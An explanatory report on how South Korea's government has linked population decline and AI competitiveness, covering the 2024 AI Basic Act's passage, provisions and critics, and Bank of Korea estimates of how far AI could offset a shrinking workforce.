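# How South Korea's Government Links Population Decline, AI Competitiveness and the AI Basic Act

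## Population decline and the "top three" goal under President Yoon, to September 2024

South Korea has one of the world's lowest birth rates and a shrinking working-age population. Its government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, behind only the United States and China. In December 2024 the National Assembly, the country's parliament, passed a general AI law, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust (AI Basic Act). The Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, supports the AI industry and imposes duties on companies.

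Officials have given two main reasons for promoting AI. The demographic reason is that a country with fewer workers needs tools that let each of them produce more. The competitive reason is that a country's wealth and security increasingly depend on AI, so Korea must not fall behind its rivals. Both lead to much the same spending, so they are easy to conflate. Under Yoon Suk Yeol, president from 2022 to 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) mostly gave the demographic reason, presenting AI as a way out of the country's low birth rate, while Yoon himself mostly argued from competition.

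### Births and the working-age population

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable without migration. South Korea's rate reached its low of 0.72 in 2023, then rose to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again*. The rise then sped up, with the rate reaching 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). Births in the first nine months of 2026 rose 14.3% to 218,896, the fastest growth for the period since records began in 1981.

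The Ministry of Data and Statistics attributes the rise in births to more marriages, warmer attitudes to having children and a larger number of people in their 30s. The last of these causes will fade as that group ages. Deaths still exceeded births by 48,975 from January to September, as Kim (2026) reported in *1~9월 출생아 14.3% 늘어 역대 최대…서울·경기 주도*. Immigration has kept the total population from falling. The 2025 census counted 51.82 million people, 0.02% more than a year earlier, although the number of Korean nationals fell 0.1% (The Korea Times, *Korea's population slightly up in 2025 on immigration*, 2026).

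A rise in births in 2026 would not enlarge the working-age population, officially ages 15 to 64, until 2041. In December 2023 the statistics office projected that this population would fall 55%, from 36.74 million in 2022 to 16.58 million in 2072. Daum's *Population forecast to drop below 50 million by 2033* gives the starting figure, and JIBS's *2072년 생산연령인구 1,658명까지↓* gives the end figure. The projection already assumed that the fertility rate would recover to above 1.0 after 2036.

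Births have so far exceeded that projection. The office expected about 220,000 in 2025, but the final count was 254,300, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). If births stay above the projection, the later decades will be somewhat better than projected, but the next 15 years will not.

The working-age share of the population matters as much as the number of working-age people. The share peaked at 73.4% in 2012 and should fall to 45.8% in 2072, according to The Asia Business Daily's *In 50 Years, South Korea's Population Drops to 36 Million*. It fell below 70% for the first time in the 2025 census, Financial News reported in *South Korea Enters the Era of an 'Aging Nation'* (2026).

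### What fewer workers do to output

A country's total output is the number of workers multiplied by what each produces. If the workforce shrinks by 1% a year for 20 years, about 82% of the workers remain (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). To keep total output constant, each of them has to produce about 22% more (1/0.82 ≈ 1.22), a rise of about 1% a year.

Output per person is easier to maintain, because a smaller population needs less total output. If the population falls by 0.5% a year over the same 20 years, about 90% of it remains. Total output can then fall by 10% without reducing output per person, and output per worker needs to rise by only about 11%. If the population and workforce shrank at the same rate, output per worker would not need to rise at all. In Korea, however, the workforce is set to shrink much faster than the population.

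Under the official projection, South Korea's total population falls by 30% between 2022 and 2072, from 51.67 million to 36.22 million, and its working-age population falls by 55%. To keep total output level, output per person of working age would have to rise by about 120%, or 1.6% a year for 50 years. To keep output per head of total population level, it would have to rise by about 55%, or 0.9% a year. These calculations assume that everyone aged 15 to 64 works and nobody older does, so longer careers or a higher employment rate would reduce the growth needed in output per worker.

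Whether the target should be total output or output per person depends on the purpose. Living standards depend on output per person, while military spending, the burden of existing public debt and a country's rank among the world's economies depend more on total output. A government that wants to be third in the world therefore has a reason to worry about total output that a government concerned only with living standards would not.

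### The ministry's case in April 2024

The Ministry of Science and ICT was already linking AI to population in January 2024, when the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, met the heads of large technology companies. The Korea Times reported the meeting under the headline *Korea needs AI-based innovation to find breakthrough in falling birthrate, aging population* (2024). The government made the link more fully on 4 April, when the ministry launched an AI strategy council of officials, business leaders and academics. At the council's first meeting, the government presented the AI revolution as a golden opportunity to overcome structural crises such as low growth and the low birth rate, according to Smart City Korea's *Government launches ‘AI Strategy Highest Level Council’*.

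That English account is a machine translation of a government release, and it contains errors in some of the numbers. It lists "7102 tasks" for 69 billion won, while The Korea Times' *Gov't launches AI governance body with experts* (2024) reports 710.2 billion won ($527 million) across 69 areas. The translation's four budget lines add up to exactly 710.2 billion won when the missing decimal points are restored. The newspaper also mentions low growth and declining births together, so the population argument is unlikely to be a translation error.

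The budget gives some idea of what the argument meant in practice. The largest line, 288.1 billion won, went to workplaces, including gradual automation in manufacturing and farming. Another 230.9 billion won was for AI skills and safe AI infrastructure, and 115.7 billion won was for public administration. The smallest line, 75.5 billion won, was for daily life, in which the ministry included elderly care and childcare. Automation and elderly care are clearly useful in an ageing country, but most of the programme would also make sense in a country with a high birth rate.

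The ministry's main evidence was an estimate it had produced with the consulting firm Bain & Company. They estimated that successfully introducing AI throughout Korea's economy would bring gains worth 310 trillion won a year as of 2026, or roughly $230 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Added sales, for example from new products with AI built in, would contribute 123 trillion won, and lower costs through efficiency and automation would contribute 185 trillion. (These add up to 308 trillion, so the total looks rounded.) Services would gain 136 trillion won and manufacturing 77 trillion. The ministry added that if the extra sales led to higher GDP, annual economic growth would be 1.8 percentage points higher on average.

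That estimate depends heavily on two conditions. One is that AI is adopted successfully across the economy in under three years. The figure is what the economy would gain once companies had bought the systems, retrained their staff and reorganised their work, and does not measure how likely they were to do so by 2026. The ministry's 710.2 billion won was less than 0.25% of the promised annual gain, so private firms would have had to make almost all of the effort.

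The other condition, that sales turn into GDP, holds only in part, because GDP counts value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from others. If a Korean company sells an AI service for 100 won and pays 40 won of that to a foreign cloud provider, at most 60 won enters Korean GDP. The net gain is smaller still if the customer bought the service in place of an older Korean product.

The ministry's growth figure does not seem to account for any of this. Korea's GDP in 2023 was roughly 2,240 trillion won on the statistics then in use. Added sales of 123 trillion won are about 5.5% of that, or 1.8 points a year when spread over the three years to 2026. The ministry may have calculated its figure differently, but this reconstruction matches it closely. If the reconstruction is right, 1.8 points is the most that the extra sales could have added to annual growth. The gain would also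 have been temporary, because growth would drop back once the new sales had arrived, while the working-age population would keep falling for decades.

The 185 trillion won of cost savings is more relevant to the labour shortage. If software lets 80 people do the work of 100, a firm that can hire only 80 keeps its output, whereas in a country with plentiful labour the economy gains only when the other 20 find other work. Automation could therefore be worth more in a shrinking country, if it is used in the jobs that are going unfilled. However, the 1.8-point figure is based on sales, so it doesn't measure how many missing workers AI could replace. A later Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry study, Kim (2025), *성장을 통한 저출생·고령화 적응 전략*, estimated that AI would add at most 0.66 points to potential growth for 2024 to 2040, little more than a third of the ministry's number.

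"Overcoming" the low birth rate was loose wording in any case. AI might make up for some of the output lost because fewer children are born, but the estimate does not cover how many children people have.

### Third place, by what measure?

The Asia Business Daily reported in *Launch of Public-Private-Academic Joint 'AI Strategy Supreme Threat Council'* that the new council's stated aim was to make Korea one of the top three AI powers. Five days later, on 9 April 2024, Yoon took up the goal at a meeting on semiconductors. He announced that Korea would join the "G3" in AI technology and invest 9.4 trillion won ($6.94 billion) in AI and AI chips by 2027, with a further 1.4 trillion won fund for chip companies. He called the contest over semiconductors an "industrial war" and said he would personally oversee a national AI committee.

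The Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Issue Review Meeting' Hosted* covers Yoon's remarks in detail, including the water pipeline for a new chip complex, but does not mention population. A Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE (2024) described the plan alongside the support that the United States, China and Japan were giving their own chip industries.

The written plan, the AI-Semiconductor Initiative (*AI-반도체 이니셔티브(안)*, 2024), followed on 25 April as a joint document of several South Korean ministries. Its background section mentions population in one line, which describes AI as a promising breakthrough for global problems, including low births, ageing, slow growth and high interest rates. The next several pages are about competition, and in them the ministries wrote of a global AI war whose outcome the next three years would decide. Their project list includes robots for nursing and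 personal care, which an ageing country could use, but they presented these as a promising market for Korean chips.

Korea's standing in the same document depends on the measure. The ministries cited a ranking by Tortoise Media, a British company, that placed Korea sixth in 2023. They also claimed that only the United States, China and Korea had a complete domestic AI industry, from cloud services and chips to models and users. By that test, Korea was already in the top three. On a scale that sets American AI technology at 100, Korea rose from 87.4 in 2019 to 89.1 in 2021, then slipped to 88.9 in 2022.

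Korea does much worse in counts of leading models, where a country can rank third and still be far behind second. Jang, in *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, puts the number of "notable" AI models developed in 2024 at 40 for the United States, 15 for China and one for Korea. Korean private investment in AI was about one eightieth of the American figure.

### Yoon on population

Yoon often talked about population in the same months, but he proposed other remedies. At a news conference on 9 May 2024, he pledged a new ministry to raise the birth rate. *South Korea's president is establishing a new ministry* (Choi, Kang and Kim, 2024) treats his promise at the same event to support semiconductor makers as a separate matter. In June he declared a national population emergency.

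Yoon gave his fullest account of the subject that summer in a televised briefing on 29 August. He described the population crisis as a task that spans education, health care, employment, housing and welfare, and asked the National Assembly to approve the new ministry quickly. He said young people felt they had no room to think about marriage and children, and he wanted to lower the cost of housing and child-rearing and make it easier to combine work and family life. In his view, the "fundamental solution" was to draw people and businesses out of the Seoul region.

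The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon: "Population Strategy Planning Department Must Be Launched Quickly"* mentions AI only in connection with school textbooks. To address the supply of workers, Yoon instead proposed at the briefing that the wage system be changed so that skilled older people could stay in their jobs.

Most of these measures aim to increase births, while the ministry's April argument was about coping with how few there had been. A government can sensibly do both, so Yoon could treat the birth rate and AI as separate subjects without contradicting himself. Because he did, his alarm about the birth rate is poor evidence for why he wanted AI.

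In his speech at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting that Korea hosted with Britain in May 2024, Yoon said that AI innovation would provide a new engine of growth and help with global challenges. This was an obvious opportunity to link AI to population decline, but he used climate as his example, and the full text does not mention population (*Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

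### The presidential AI council

On 26 September 2024 Yoon launched the presidential AI council, which he had promised in April. He chaired it, with 30 members from outside government and ten of ministerial rank. Yoon declared a "national all-out effort" to reach the top three. He argued that AI was becoming crucial to national capability and economic growth, and that the major countries were competing fiercely to dominate it. The official summary, *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), covers chips, computing centres, deepfakes and copyright, but does not mention births or ageing.

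The 2027 deadline comes from press reports of the speech. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"* reports that Yoon said experts regard the United States, China, Singapore, France, the United Kingdom and South Korea as the AI powers, and that he called a place in the top three "not impossible". To take third place behind the United States and China, South Korea would have to rank above Singapore, France and the United Kingdom.

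Yoon spoke about AI, population or both on five occasions between April and September 2024, not counting the June declaration. He did not propose AI as a replacement for missing workers on any of those five occasions. The records of four of them are summaries or news reports, which might have left out a passing remark but would probably have included a central argument.

The ministry put forward a national AI strategy at the council's first meeting, and its reasoning had moved closer to the president's. It now held that AI would determine the country's economy and security, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Administration "Securing 10 AI Unicorns and 200,000 Talents by 2030"*. Bain's figure of 310 trillion won, presented in April as what Korea would gain if adoption succeeded, had by September become a gain the government planned to achieve by 2026. Private companies were to invest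 65 trillion won over four years, with state support through tax relief and loans. The ministry also promised to have an AI Basic Act in place before the end of the year.

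## The AI Basic Act of December 2024: what it promotes and what it requires

The plan for a general AI law predates Yoon's presidency. The government put one on its agenda in a national AI strategy in December 2019, and the first bill reached the National Assembly in July 2020. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, 12 days after impeaching Yoon.

### How the Assembly made the law

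*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives a detailed account of those years. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is well informed but not neutral. He advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the European Union's approach to AI, and later helped the presidential AI council draft proposals to amend the Act.

Members of the 2020–2024 Assembly proposed eleven bills based on drafting by the Ministry of Science and ICT. A subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023. The ministry wanted the law to include the principle "allow first, regulate later", under which companies could bring AI products to market and the state would step in afterwards if necessary. Civic groups protested, and in August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended deleting the principle. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended.

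Members of the next Assembly introduced 19 bills. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, counted five from Yoon's party, 12 from the opposition and two from both jointly. The science and ICT committee merged the bills on 26 November 2024. The new text left out "allow first, regulate later" and changed "high-risk AI" to the milder "high-impact AI". Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* counts 20 bills and dates the first to 2021, but the ministry and the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both count 19 and date the first to July 2020. A bill with nearly the Act's present title appeared in July 2021, which may explain the later date.

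Yoon declared martial law on 3 December and soon withdrew it, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. Three days later, the Assembly's judiciary committee took up the AI bill. Members disagreed about its scope and about copyright in AI training data, and the ministry answered that "follow-up legislation can be enacted", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. The committee's chairman also wanted to pass the bill first and fix any gaps by amendment. The full Assembly then approved it by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*.

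The bill survived Yoon's fall because it also had opposition support. Jo In-cheol, an opposition member from the city of Gwangju, introduced one of the 19 original bills in June 2024 as his first in the Assembly. He wanted to raise national competitiveness, protect human rights and establish Gwangju as a leading AI city (The Asia Business Daily, *Laying the Foundation for the Advancement of South Korea's AI Industry*). When the merged law passed, he too cited intensifying global competition to argue for it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol*. The main parties therefore shared the competitive case for the law. APC, an international network of civil society groups, noted that only such groups opposed it.

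### The ministry's reasons

In a press release on the day of the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) argued that AI was coming to determine countries' economies and security, and that the leading countries were racing to innovate and set the rules. It said Korea needed a basic law to make its AI more competitive and give people reason to trust it. The minister, Yoo Sang-im, said the Act would reduce uncertainty for companies amid fierce international competition and encourage large public and private investment. He called it an important milestone toward becoming one of the top three AI powers.

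These points form one argument: companies that know the rules are more likely to invest, and investment is supposed to lift Korea's rank. The release does not mention births, ageing or the workforce, although in April the same ministry, under a previous minister, had presented AI as a way to overcome the low birth rate. The omission is somewhat significant because the release also covers security, small firms, computing centres and foreign legislation.

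The ministry's argument about uncertainty was reasonable. While 19 bills were competing, companies could not know which rules they would face, and the Act settled that. But it left important details to the enforcement decree, including how large an AI system had to be before extra safety duties applied. Technology companies welcomed the end of the legal uncertainty and asked for more discussion of the details, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*.

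The ministry had cited the EU's AI Act and an American executive order of October 2023 as evidence that leading countries were writing rules for AI. That evidence looked weaker after President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, one day before Korea promulgated its Act.

Park also argues that the ministry chose one law for all industries partly to secure its own authority over AI before other ministries could claim it, a motive that has nothing to do with population and little to do with foreign rivals. Part of the ministry descends from a telecommunications regulator that had already extended its reach from phone networks to internet services. In Park's account, the ministry also wanted a law quickly because the Korean public and media tend to blame the government when an accident happens and no law is in place to punish those responsible.

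According to Park, ministry officials implied informally that their main aim was a legal basis for promoting AI, and that they saw the duties on companies as necessary to win support from civic groups and progressive lawmakers. This is one participant's account of private remarks, but it fits the public record, which shows that the earlier bill failed after objections from the same groups. If Park is right, the ministry wanted a law because of competition, but much of what the law requires of companies came from domestic bargaining.

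### Population in the text of the Act

Under Article 1, the Act's purposes are to protect human rights and dignity, improve the quality of life and strengthen "national competitiveness" (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2025). Addressing population decline is not one of the listed purposes.

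None of the 42 article headings in the official English list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) refers to population, births, ageing or a labour shortage. A clause inside an article could still mention one of these, most likely in Article 16, on helping organisations adopt AI, or Article 21, on securing professionals. The Act includes incentives to attract foreign AI experts, but these are not necessarily a response to population decline, because a country with a high birth rate can also be short of AI experts.

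An amendment to the law that the Assembly passed in December 2025 provides for policymakers to hear from people who may find AI hard to use, such as disabled and elderly people, and for financial help with using it, according to The Legal Wire. The amendment treats age as a barrier to using AI and does not present AI as a substitute for missing workers. The government's AI ethics principles (2026) list ageing with climate change, disasters and regional gaps as problems that AI is helping to address, but do not present it as the reason for having an AI law.

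### What the Act promotes

Most of the Act sets out how the state will support AI. The science minister must draw up an AI master plan every three years. The Act also gives a legal basis to the presidential AI council and to an institute for AI safety research.

Chapter III sets out support for industry, covering research, technical standards, training data, start-ups, exports and specialists. The government can designate AI clusters, districts where AI companies and facilities gather, and must give special support to small and medium-sized firms. It can also help pay for data centres, which house the computers companies use to train and run AI models.

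Some of the Act's most concrete provisions concern training data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group that studies data policy, the government must select and fund projects that produce training data and set up a single system for supplying it to private companies. For example, a small firm that could not afford to collect thousands of labelled medical images might obtain them through this system.

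Article 16 matters most for the claim that AI can make up for a shortage of workers. The gains that the ministry estimated in April 2024 depended on organisations adopting AI, and this article lets the government help them adopt it. Building data centres and supporting AI start-ups would do much less for a small factory that cannot find staff, unless someone turns the technology into something the factory can use. But the Act mostly provides authority and plans rather than money, so its effect on adoption depends on later budgets.

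### What the Act requires of companies

The duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning organisations or individuals that develop and supply AI, or that offer products and services using AI developed by others. The Act also applies to activity abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, but it exempts AI used only for national defence or security. Unlike the EU's law, it does not ban any uses of AI.

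"High-impact AI" means systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and that operate in a listed area. The list includes energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, the use of biometric data in criminal investigations, hiring, lending, public services and the assessment of school pupils. An ageing country may most want AI in health care and public services, to do the work of people it cannot hire. The law's safeguards therefore matter to the demographic argument for AI, although its drafters did not make that argument.

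| Article | What an operator must do | Force of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI | Binding, with a fine for failing to do so |
| 31 | Label the output of generative AI, and make realistic artificial sound, images and video clearly recognisable | Binding, with a fine for defying an order to comply |
| 32 | For systems trained with more than a set amount of computing: find and reduce risks, monitor accidents and report to the ministry | Binding, with a fine for defying an order to comply |
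| 33 | Check before supplying a system whether it is high-impact | Binding, but with no fine of its own; asking the ministry to confirm the result is optional |
| 34 | For high-impact AI: manage risks, plan how to explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records | Binding, with a fine for defying an order to comply |
| 35 | Assess effects on people's basic rights in advance | Encouraged only |
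| 36 | For large foreign operators without a Korean office: appoint a domestic representative | Binding, with a fine for failing to do so |

An operator can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for three breaches: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a required representative, or disobeying a corrective or suspension order from the ministry. If a company sells loan-assessment software without a risk-management plan, the ministry must first investigate and order it to comply, and can fine it only if it refuses.

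The fine is negligible for a large company. The enforcement decree later made annual turnover of at least 1 trillion won one of the tests for whether a foreign operator must appoint a representative, and the maximum fine is 0.003% of that sum. An order to suspend a product could cost such a company far more, so the ministry's orders are a stronger sanction than its fines.

Under Article 35, operators "shall endeavor" to assess how high-impact AI would affect basic rights, and public bodies must give priority to products that have undergone an assessment. This gives firms that sell to state-run hospitals a commercial reason to do one, but firms with only private customers have much less reason. The ministry cannot order a firm to do an assessment or fine it for declining.

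### An employer with a screening tool

Park uses an example to show whom these duties protect. A developer builds software that assesses job applicants. A start-up resells it unchanged to an employer, who uses it to reject an applicant. If the software makes the decision without a recruiter, it clearly counts as high-impact AI.

The developer and the reseller are both operators, so they must check whether the software is high-impact and tell its users that it runs on AI. They must also manage its risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. They need a plan for explaining its results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to train it, as far as is technically feasible. They should try to assess its effects on basic rights, but the law does not require it.

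Most of this protection goes to "users", whom the Act defines as people or organisations that receive AI products or services. The ministry's guidelines of January 2026 treat the employer as a user. On that reading, the developer and the reseller must notify and protect the employer, the employer has no duties under these articles, and nobody has to tell the applicant that software made the decision. The only provision written for people in the applicant's position is the impact assessment, which is voluntary. On the same reading, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system is a protected user, but its patients are not.

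Park thinks this reading is mistaken. In his view, the Act's phrase for operators that provide services "by use of" other companies' AI more naturally describes the employer, which would then have its own duties. Before the guidelines existed, Future of Privacy Forum also read the Act as distinguishing in effect between companies that develop AI and companies that deploy it. But even on Park's reading, the notice in Article 31 goes to users, and an applicant who never receives the software may not be one. Under the EU's law, by contrast, an employer that uses high-risk AI has duties towards the people it affects.

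Duties towards the employer could still help the applicant indirectly. For example, an employer that knows the software's main criteria and training data is more likely to notice if it unfairly rejects older applicants. This helps only if the employer looks for the problem and wants to fix it. The applicant may gain more from a separate law, the Personal Information Protection Act. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, notes that Article 37-2 of that act gives people rights of consent and information when AI uses their personal data.

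### Too blunt, or too kind to industry?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, wants the Act to do more to promote AI and less to regulate it. Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar, writing for ITIF, praise the provisions on data, clusters, talent and international expansion as systematic and forward-looking, and suggest that other countries could learn from them. They think the regulatory provisions threaten those strengths, and that computing thresholds, labels and the high-impact category create paperwork without making companies more accountable. They also object to rules that favour small firms because they think these rules could keep Korean companies from reaching the scale they need to compete globally.

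ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposes narrowing the definition of an AI system to systems that use machine learning and rely on parameters unknown to the provider or user. This would probably exclude a simple scoring formula whose weights both know, although an employer can use such a formula to reject job applicants just as unfairly. The present definition is broad but imposes few burdens by itself, because the main duties apply only to high-impact, generative or very large systems.

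ITIF has a better case on labels and thresholds, and Park supports parts of it. The labelling duties apply to companies that supply AI tools, but the Act does not cover ordinary users, who make most deepfakes. A threshold based on training compute also doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer a question, which now contributes a great deal to what the most capable systems can do.

Yang, who wrote about the Act's limits in social security, sees the opposite imbalance. He describes the Act as a mix of a European model that stresses basic rights and an American model that stresses industry, with more weight on industry. The small fines and the voluntary impact assessment support his view.

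Korean civic groups had warned of this since 2023, when they opposed a bill that they thought focused only on promoting the AI industry. In November 2024, four of them, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, issued a statement asking whom the Act was for. They wanted strong protection of basic rights and a ban on certain uses of AI, as in the EU. The National Human Rights Commission largely agreed. In 2023 it had called for human rights impact assessments and the removal of the principle "allow first, regulate later". The Assembly removed that principle but made the assessments voluntary and did not ban any uses of AI.

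Before the Act passed, the ministry defended it as a balance between promotion and regulation, but afterwards the ministry emphasized innovation more. In January 2026 it answered fears of overregulation by saying that the Act concentrated on promoting industry and followed a principle of "minimum necessary regulation". This was a fair reply to ITIF, but in making it the ministry conceded much of what Yang and the civic groups had said. The ministry's guidelines recommend that companies consider the people affected by high-impact AI as well as its users, but, as Park points out, Article 34 does not require them to.

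## President Lee's case for AI and the evidence on a shrinking workforce

Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025, two months after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. He kept the goal of joining the top three AI powers and increased its funding. In November 2025 he also proposed AI as a response to low births and ageing, a link that Yoon had not made in his main speeches on either subject. Lee did not explain how AI would help. Economists, many of them at the Bank of Korea, the central bank, have tried to estimate how much it could help.

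### Plans of July and August 2025

Lee's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, previously ran the LG group's AI research institute. In his inaugural speech on 17 July 2025, Bae promised to pursue the top-three goal, build more computing centres and quickly draft the detailed rules under the AI Basic Act. He also wanted to keep AI experts in Korea and attract others from abroad, according to MLex's *New South Korea science minister vows prompt action to bolster AI capabilities* (2025). Those experts are the people who build AI, and MLex's summary does not mention AI replacing missing workers elsewhere in the economy.

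The government's five-year plan followed in August. Jiyeun Chang summarises it, along with the finance ministry's spending plan for 2025 to 2029, in *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy*. AI was the government's first strategy for an "innovation economy", with investment in robotics, cars, shipbuilding, home appliances, chips and factory automation. The plans connect AI to the workforce mainly through training. Schools and adult courses would teach people to use AI, and the labour ministry would rebuild its vocational programmes around new technology.

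Chang, a researcher at the Korea Labor Institute, thinks AI may ease the effects of ageing on the labour market in the long run by raising productivity, but she considers the shortage of jobs for young people more urgent.

### Lee's speeches, September to November 2025

On 8 September 2025 Lee relaunched the presidential AI council as the National AI Strategy Committee. In a speech to ministers and the committee's private-sector members, he called the top-three vision a "core survival strategy" and warned that Korea would face technological dependency, industrial decline and deepening inequality if it hesitated. Two long reports of the speech, Financial News' *President Lee* (2025) and Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Launched*, do not mention births, ageing or a labour shortage.

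Most of this resembled Yoon's position, but Lee put more weight on inequality. He wanted everyone to be able to use AI and every region to benefit from its development, and he said the state had to keep AI from widening the gap for disadvantaged people. He also called for regulating AI from what Financial News translates as an "AI negative" perspective. This probably means negative-list regulation, which permits anything the law does not forbid. If so, it is close to the "allow first, regulate later" principle that the Assembly had left out of the AI Basic Act.

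Lee addressed population on 1 November at the Gyeongju leaders' summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. He proposed a joint framework to "seek solutions to demographic issues using AI technology" (Seong, 2025, *President Lee*). He did not say which demographic issues AI would solve, or how.

At the same session Lee promised a "Global AI Basic Society". He uses "AI basic society" to mean one in which everyone has access to AI and shares its benefits, so that innovation leads to inclusive growth. Yoon had mostly talked about catching up with the leading countries. Lee shared that goal but also promised that everyone would benefit. That promise does not depend on population decline. Lee also presented AI, demographics and culture as three separate pillars for the region.

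Three days later, on 4 November, he presented the 2026 budget to the National Assembly. It put 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) into AI, up from 3.3 trillion in 2025. Lee based his case on competition and national survival, saying that in the AI era "being a day late means falling a generation behind". Of that money, 7.5 trillion won would pay for talent and infrastructure. Only 2.6 trillion, about a quarter, was for introducing AI in industry, daily life and public services, where it could do work that employers cannot find people to do.

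Lee turned to population decline later in the speech and proposed measures other than AI. To reverse the falling birth rate, he would raise the upper age for child allowance from 7 to 8, and eventually to 12. He would also increase the number of state-supported jobs for older people from 1.1 million to 1.15 million and give residents of depopulated areas 150,000 won (about $100) a month. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2025) prints the full speech, which does not link AI to population decline. Lee recalled that APEC had agreed to address both AI and low births and ageing, but he listed them as separate challenges. Falling births also mean fewer conscripts, but he justified his promise of an "elite smart force" for the military on grounds of self-reliance.

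### How much lost output AI could replace

In February 2025 the Bank of Korea published a study of AI and the economy, written with economists from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its English version, *Transforming the Future* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), scores occupations on exposure and complementarity. Exposure measures how far AI's abilities overlap with the skills a job needs. Complementarity measures how well the job is protected from replacement, and AI is more likely to help workers in jobs that score high on it. About 24% of Korean jobs, many of them professional, scored high on both. Another 27%, including many clerical jobs, had high exposure but low complementarity, which puts them at more risk.

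The economists used these shares in a model in which AI affects output through three channels. It can take over tasks from people, help people do their tasks better, or raise productivity across all jobs. Every scenario includes the first channel. Scenario 1 adds the second, scenario 2 adds the third, and scenario 3 adds both.

They then estimated that ageing alone would reduce output by 16.5% between 2023 and 2050 if people of each age and sex kept working at the same rates as now. Output falls by a smaller percentage than labour because buildings and machines remain. If capital is unchanged and labour's share of income is 0.517, as in the study, losing 30% of labour reduces output by about 17% (0.70^0.517 ≈ 0.83).

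The last column below combines the 16.5% loss with the gain from AI in each scenario. In scenario 3, for example, 0.835 × 1.126 ≈ 0.94, so output ends up 6% lower.

| Scenario | Gain in total factor productivity | Gain in output | Output change by 2050 with ageing and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI also helps workers | 1.1% | 8.4% | −9.5% |
| 2: AI also raises productivity in all jobs | 2.1% | 4.2% | −13.0% |
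| 3: both | 3.2% | 12.6% | −6.0% |

AI would have to raise output by about 20% (1/0.835 ≈ 1.20) to fully offset the effect of ageing. The best scenario provides almost two-thirds of that increase. This might be enough to protect living standards, because the population will probably fall by more than 6% over the same period, but it would not keep the whole economy at its present size.

Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In scenario 3 it rises by only 3.2%, so about three-quarters of the output gain has to come from more labour or capital. Since Korea is short of labour, this implies heavy private investment in equipment.

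The speed of the gain matters as much as its size. Spread over the 27 years to 2050, a 12.6% gain adds about 0.44 percentage points a year to growth, while ageing subtracts about 0.67. In a lecture on 6 March 2026, Jong-Wha Lee, an economist at Korea University, gave a figure of 1.3 points for a scenario in which the whole gain arrives within a decade. RIETI's *Demographic Change and Korea’s Growth Prospects* (2026), a summary by the Japanese institute that hosted him, also gives international estimates ranging from about 0.1 points a year by Daron Acemoglu, which would offset little of the loss from ageing, to 1.3 by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel.

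Besides AI, another possible remedy is to move workers and capital to more productive firms. This could add 0.22 points a year, according to Global Issues' *South Korea's Rapid Aging Doesn’t Have to Be Economic Destiny* (2025), a republished article by IMF economists. Together with 0.44 points from AI, that would roughly cancel the drag from ageing if both worked in full.

Jong-Wha Lee estimates the drag at about 0.8 percentage points a year. He thinks more work by women and older people, better skills, more capital and faster technical progress could together offset about one point. He is fairly optimistic because the growth accounting in his slides attributes only 0.34 points of the economy's 3.33% annual growth between 2010 and 2019 to a larger quantity of labour, against 1.79 points to physical capital. But his one-point estimate already includes faster technical progress, so adding the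 gain from AI to it would count some of that gain twice.

### Time saved at work

Scenarios 2 and 3 assume that AI raises productivity in all jobs. Chang and colleagues looked for such an effect in records of Korean firms from 2017 to 2022, comparing AI users with other firms and adjusting for industry, year, size, age and earlier performance. AI users had higher profit per employee but not significantly higher revenue per employee. In a more detailed test, productivity gains appeared only in large, mature firms. The records end just as generative AI was arriving, so they provide little evidence about the technology in use now.

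More recently, the Bank of Korea asked workers how much time AI saves them. Three of its economists, Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026), found that AI had reduced working time by 3.8%, or about 1.5 hours a week, and estimated that this could raise productivity by about 1%. By the next survey, of 16,342 workers in August and September 2026, the saving had grown to 9.2%, or 3.7 hours a week. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs had risen from 51.8% to 66.5% in a year.

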